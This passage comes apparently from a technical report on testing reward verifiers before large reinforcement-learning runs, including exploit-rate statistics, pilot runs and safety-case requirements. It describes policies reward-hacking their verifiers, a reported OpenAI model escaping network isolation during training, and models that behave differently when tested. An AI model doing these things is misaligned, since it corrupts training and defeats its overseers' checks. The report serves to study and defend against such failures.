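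A small pilot will mainly miss exploits that require skill. In EleutherAI's experiments, the exploits that appeared late in training were generally more complicated, such as reading the expected answer from the verifier's memory while the program runs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model failed to find many kinds of exploit even when the prompt asked for them. If a pilot with such a model finds no exploits, that is almost no evidence about whether a stronger policy would find them.

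Pilot runs with small policies can also miss false negatives. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker recognised about 92% of correct answers from strong reasoning models, a lower share than for weaker models. They attribute this to complex questions that only the stronger models can answer, where the checker wrongly rejects their correct answers. A small policy rarely produces those answers, so a pilot with one overestimates the share of correct answers the checker will recognise.

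The number of outputs scored also limits what a pilot can detect, regardless of the model's capability. Suppose the reference verifier scores 1,000 outputs at each of five checkpoints and finds no exploits. By the rule of three, the average exploit rate in the pilot is then probably below 3 in 5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, a run with 9.2 million outputs would still include about 5,500 exploits, enough for training to reinforce. Halving this upper bound requires scoring twice as many outputs. A more efficient way to find exploits is to add a targeted sample of outputs that are unusually short, repetitive or highly rewarded, as long as the developer keeps it separate from the random sample used to estimate the rate.

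A long pilot with a small policy and a short one with the full-size policy can reveal different exploits, so it is worth running both if the budget allows. The long pilot can reveal exploits that take hundreds of steps to spread, like the one Huang and colleagues saw at iteration 450, while the short one can reveal those that only the full-size policy can write. Neither will reveal an exploit that requires both the full-size policy and a long run.

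## How much testing is enough to begin a large run

After an attack, a pressure sweep and a pilot run, a developer may know of no exploit that still works. Whether the large run can then begin depends on how far that result extends to the policy the run will produce. The developer can answer part of this question with statistics, but the rest depends on assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

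### From a clean test to a decision

Written out in full, the inference from a clean test to a decision to train looks like this:

1. The attacker was at least as able as the policy will become.
2. Its attempts covered what the policy will try.
3. The judge recognised every exploit the attacker produced.
4. The verifier and its environment will not change during the run.
5. The policy will therefore find no exploit, and training may begin.

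A large run is usually meant to produce a policy more capable than the models available beforehand, so the first premise may hold at the start and fail by the end. Letting the attacker read the verifier's code makes up for some of the difference. A developer can also repeat the attack with the policy itself as it improves. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the sandboxes that contain its models. If a developer does the same with the verifier, the premise only has to hold until the next checkpoint.

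The second premise is doubtful because an attacker told to cheat looks for tricks, while a policy can also get undeserved rewards through ordinary bad code, as in most of the early exploits in EleutherAI's experiments. Instructions can also narrow the attacker's search. After Zeng and colleagues isolated the grading of their Terminal Bench tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 19.9% of unaided attempts but in only 3.9% when it had a list of published exploits. A developer should therefore combine null outputs, ordinary samples from the policy and attackers with different instructions, because variety helps more here than adding attempts of one kind. Even then, the tests cover only the kinds of output that a person or model has come up with, and nobody had tried code-filled messages on the Gaia2 verifier until a policy wrote them.

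Judges often miss exploits, which undermines the third premise. Gupta and Joshi report that a language-model detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.63 on synthetic hacks by coding agents when it could compare ten attempts. The detector scored between 0.0 and 0.4 on semantic hacks, which a reader can spot only by understanding the task. Strong models' mistakes may be especially hard to detect. In an exploratory check with two frontier models, Zhang found that even the best judge did far worse on those models' wrong programs than on a weaker policy's.

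Judges can also report too many exploits. When Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extended tests in the main experiment, only 47.57% were clearly wrong. A developer can estimate both kinds of mistake by having people read a random sample of attempts. A hacked run may also be easier to recognise than a single hacked output. In the study with eight planted judge biases, an auditing agent that knew nothing about the judge flagged all six runs in which a policy had exploited one of those biases.

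Developers fix bugs, replace judge models and update libraries during long runs, and any of these changes can invalidate an earlier test. Some rewards also change without anyone editing them. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the policy's own majority answer served as the answer key. The reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

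The environment can change too. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI research model that got around its network isolation during training on 20 September 2026 and gained limited internet access. After such an event, a developer who had tested a verifier assuming the policy could not look anything up would have to test it again. Freezing the verifier's code and running it where the policy can't reach it makes changes rarer and easier to notice.

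### What a clean test rules out

If each attempt finds an exploit with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the exploit rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 0.05:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean attempts, the bound is about 1%. An exploit that works once in 1,000 attempts would go undetected in 300 attempts with probability $0.999^{300} \approx 0.74$. A run on 1,600 tasks with 64 attempts at each produces 102,400 rollouts. If the policy used this exploit at the same rate, the run would reward it about 100 times, even if training never made it more common.

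| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the rate | Exploits in 102,400 rollouts at that rate | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,700 | 97% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1,020 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 102 | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 10 | almost none |
| 307,200 | 0.001% | 1 | almost none |

To bring the expected number of exploits down to one, a developer would need about three clean attempts for every rollout in the run. Testing the verifier by ordinary sampling would therefore take more rollouts than training itself. A deliberate attacker can need fewer attempts. If it finds a certain exploit 100 times as often as the policy would, 300 clean attempts are as informative about that exploit as 30,000 samples from the policy. But this multiplier is unknown for exploits that nobody has found, and it is below one for those that attackers overlook.

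The table also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task usually are not. Gupta and Joshi cite an intraclass correlation of 0.53 for a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight rollouts, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. If exploits clustered to the same degree, each group would count as $8/(1 + 7 \times 0.53) \approx 1.7$ independent attempts. Three hundred attempts would then count as about 64, and the bound would rise to nearly 5%.

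A judge that misses exploits weakens the bound in a similar way. In the terminal audit, GPT-5.4 detected 44% of the exploits when it could not read the attacker's reasoning. At that detection rate, 300 attempts without a reported exploit give a bound of $3/(300 \times 0.44)$, or about 2.3%.

Developers should also be careful about selecting tasks because attacks on them failed. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5, attacking without help, could initially exploit 295 tasks across their three benchmarks, and that after hardening it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. A developer cannot count these 201 tasks as 603 clean attempts, because they were selected for having no successful attacks. A task on which each attack has a 20% chance of success would survive all three attempts about half the time.

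### Why the bound does not cover a changing policy

The bound, like any error rate measured before training, applies only to outputs like those tested. Even if the attacker is an exact copy of the starting policy, rewarding one exploit during training makes further exploits more likely.

Once training starts to reward an exploit, a tighter bound on its initial rate helps little. Suppose an exploit starts at 1 in 1,000 outputs, and each update in which it earns a reward multiplies its odds by 1.1. It will make up half of all outputs after about 73 such updates. If it starts at 1 in 10,000, this takes about 97. Lowering the bound from the first rate to the second takes ten times as much testing, but it delays this point by only 24 of these updates. The rarer exploit would also take longer to appear for the first time, which helps in a short run but much less in a long one.

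A clean test still has some value when the policy is changing, because it means that the policy probably has no exploits that are already common. Those would spread soonest, so the developer has longer to notice any others.

### Three positions on when to start

One argument for hardening the verifier thoroughly before training is that a policy may keep a bad habit it learned from a fault in the verifier, even after the developer repairs the fault. There is also some evidence that hardening works under training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Li's team retrained judges on the strings that had fooled them. Over ten seeds, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives across two datasets. However, a fresh search still found strings that fooled the retrained judges 8.75% to 31% of the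 time. Only seven of the surveyed studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives in training, and each covered one task or a few models.

The case for starting early and scaling in stages is that some faults appear only in the outputs of the policy being trained, so more testing beforehand can't reveal them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, and then restored limited access.

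Staged training depends on continued checks, but they don't have to cover everything. In a study of policies trained on their own majority answers, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, provided the researchers chose those problems deliberately instead of at random. In Egashira's experiments, having a trusted judge score every tenth step delayed training that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required the judge at every second step. For a run with 9.2 million scores, these schedules would require about 920,000 and 4.6 million trusted verdicts, respectively, so the judge would have to be a program rather than a human expert.

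A third position, which Zhang attributes to a 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, is that any fixed reward eventually fails as policies become more capable. A verifier checks a limited set of properties, while a more capable policy can produce a wider range of outputs that have those properties. The theorem on hackable rewards supports the first half of this argument, since nearly every imperfect reward ranks some worse policy above a better one. As capability grows, training can reach more of those policies. Tests with existing models can't settle the matter, because they only sample what those models can do.

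This argument is weakest for tasks where a program can check the whole requirement, such as adding decimals. Zhang also saw no growth in false positives over 800 steps, but leaves open the hypothesis that they grow at larger scale, which those data cannot test. Even if the third position is right, a verifier only has to remain reliable until the run ends or the developer next revises it. The position therefore implies that every test result eventually goes out of date, which is a reason to retest and eventually replace the verifier, but not to refuse to train.

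Whether to harden the verifier first or scale up in stages depends on the fault. Exploits that work across tasks are better fixed before the large run, while leaks confined to single tasks can often be repaired during training. Scaling in stages is also harder to justify for agents that could affect systems outside the sandbox, because the first failure may do irreversible damage.

### The costs of auditing, strictness and a spoiled run

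More testing is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it is likely to prevent. If $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of a spoiled run, the condition is

$$C_{\text{test}} < \Delta p \times C_{\text{run}}$$

Automated audits are cheap. Rajan's repairs to nine software tasks cost a total of $3.60. Zeng's hacker-fixer loop cost $1.45 per task, and at that rate hardening all 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym would cost about $6,600. If the hardening lowered the chance of a spoiled run by 10 percentage points, it would pay for itself on any run costing more than $66,000.

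The runs in which Huang's team saw its verifier fail took about three days on 32 processors. At an assumed $2.50 per processor-hour, they cost roughly $5,800, which is less than the audit would cost. For an experiment of that size, it may be sensible to train and watch the outputs instead of auditing first. The audit would cost about 1% as much as a run 100 times as large.

Human review takes more time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with 731 public software tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. At an hour per review, the 1,430 reviews would take one person about 36 working weeks. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, compared with 200 in a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher. They also chose low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as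 the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the parallel review. The parallel review alone would have missed more than half of what the engineers found for this kind of fault, which matters most in training. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

An overly strict verifier also harms training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy scored 51.82 when trained with false negatives and 54.46 when the researchers corrected them. Using a small model to recheck only the rejected answers raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step, though the study does not report how often this model accepted wrong answers. A developer can often recover by loosening the verifier and continuing to train, since the policy has mostly missed chances to learn. But excess strictness is easy to overlook, because hard tasks also produce low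 rewards.

Errors in the reward can waste a run's computation and also damage abilities that the run was not training. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics run with noisy rewards in which Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. A model may also retain the ability to hack after it has mostly stopped hacking. Zhang notes that this happened in one branch of Beigi's experiments, where the hack rate fell to 3%. A developer who fixes the verifier and continues from the latest checkpoint may therefore keep part of the damage.

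### What developers say they require

OpenAI's published requirements increasingly take the form of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. When Anthropic sketched such arguments in 2024, it wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. Given the statistics above, such a bound would be hard to derive from clean tests alone.

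OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a staged approach. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and its own safeguards. OpenAI also said it was working to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in rewards and graders. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers. The post sets a 30-minute target for raising an alert but no limit on how often a grader may be wrong.

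OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further, stating that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The company describes full safety cases as a goal it is still working towards, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's training safety guidelines, lists several that directly concern verifiers. Developers should use AI agents to find and repair flawed training environments, and tune graders so that models do not benefit from reward hacking. They should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. This matters for pilot runs because a policy that behaves well only when tested would make a flawed verifier look sound. According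 to the Indian Express, developers should also set thresholds for this behaviour that block further progress if crossed.

Under other guidelines, a second team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The developer should also have a plan ready to pause every run that relies on the case if a new problem could invalidate it. The dissenting report seems especially useful for verifiers, because the people who built one are likely to test for the faults they already had in mind.

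OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to outside users. The company also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and runs frontier training without live internet access. It acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. According to IT之家, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape.

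These are a company's accounts of its own rules, and they cover much more than verifiers. Under these rules, as in the staged position, permission to train can be withdrawn because of a later finding. An outsider cannot tell from these accounts how much evidence a verifier needs to pass review.

### A protocol for reporting verifier tests

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe a verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. They recommend reporting the following.

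| Theme | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage; how finely it judges; its limit on output length; the separate grader used for evaluation |
| Verifier error | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with an interval, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end; the structure of the errors; attacks on model-based verifiers; the share of invalid responses |
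| Training | A reference reward beside the training reward; the final and the best checkpoint; pass@k with pass@1; several seeds or the variance |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; baselines with random and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model's data; a contamination test; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without labels | The accuracy of the reward itself, as well as of the labels the policy generates |
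| Data and release | Checked reference labels; worked examples filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Averages can hide losses on individual problems. In one study of self-generated rewards, models stopped solving 21.6% of the problems and started solving only another 0.7%, yet pass@1 held steady or improved.

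The entry on rewards without labels is included because a wrong label can still produce a correct reward. In one experiment that used the policy's majority answer as the label, only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. When the majority answer was wrong, most of the other wrong answers didn't match it, so they correctly received no reward.

Gupta and Joshi also advise against using entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy.

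The protocol sets no pass mark, and researchers do not agree on one. Plesner's team recommends prioritising precision, while Rad's team recommends maximising J. In one study, a verifier with 25% to 39% precision still helped when it only adjusted the weight of votes. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how training uses the verdict.

### Conditions for starting, stopping and retesting

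The protocol's entries can serve as conditions for a run if the developer fixes them in advance. Zhang's preregistered study did this by choosing 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss before collecting any data. Otherwise, it is tempting to explain away a bad result once the run has become expensive. A large run could reasonably start when:

1. The developer has frozen and recorded the verifier, its prompt, its extraction settings and the environment.
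2. Both error rates, with intervals, are known for the outputs of the policy that will be trained, separately for each kind of task.
3. No known exploit works across tasks, and the developer has repaired or removed every task with a confirmed exploit of its own. A good overall quality score, such as Rajan's, does not excuse one.
4. Stored correct solutions and fresh ones still pass.
5. A pilot run has ended without a widening gap, and its policy did find a deliberately planted exploit.
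6. A reference verifier is ready, with a budget for the whole run.
7. Somebody outside the team has tried to refute the case for starting, and the team has answered in writing.

The developer should pause the run if nominal reward keeps rising while the reference score falls, or if the gap between them grows by more than the agreed margin. A margin of about 5 points suits a pilot-sized check of 1,000 reference verdicts per checkpoint. A sudden change in response length, or in the share of identical or invalid responses, is a reason to read outputs at once. The developer should stop the run for any confirmed exploit that works across tasks, even a rare one, because it is likely to become more common. They should then repair the verifier and restart from a checkpoint saved before the exploit began to spread.

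Some events call for a new test even if the run looks healthy:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A change to the verifier, its prompt, a library or the sandbox | Constructed cases, stored correct solutions and known exploits |
| Harder, longer or new kinds of task | Error rates and the pressure sweep on those tasks |
| The policy now solves more tasks than the attacker can | The adaptive attack, with the current policy or a stronger model |
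| A newly published exploit or a better attacker | The attack on all tasks that share the affected code |
| The run has doubled in length since the last test | Error rates on current outputs, and a reading of random samples |

The last rule keeps the number of tests manageable. Growing a run from 102,400 to 9.2 million rollouts takes between six and seven doublings, so the run needs six scheduled retests. Each stage uses about as much computation as all the earlier ones together, so if a retest finds a fault that appeared after the previous test, the developer loses at most about half of the work done so far.
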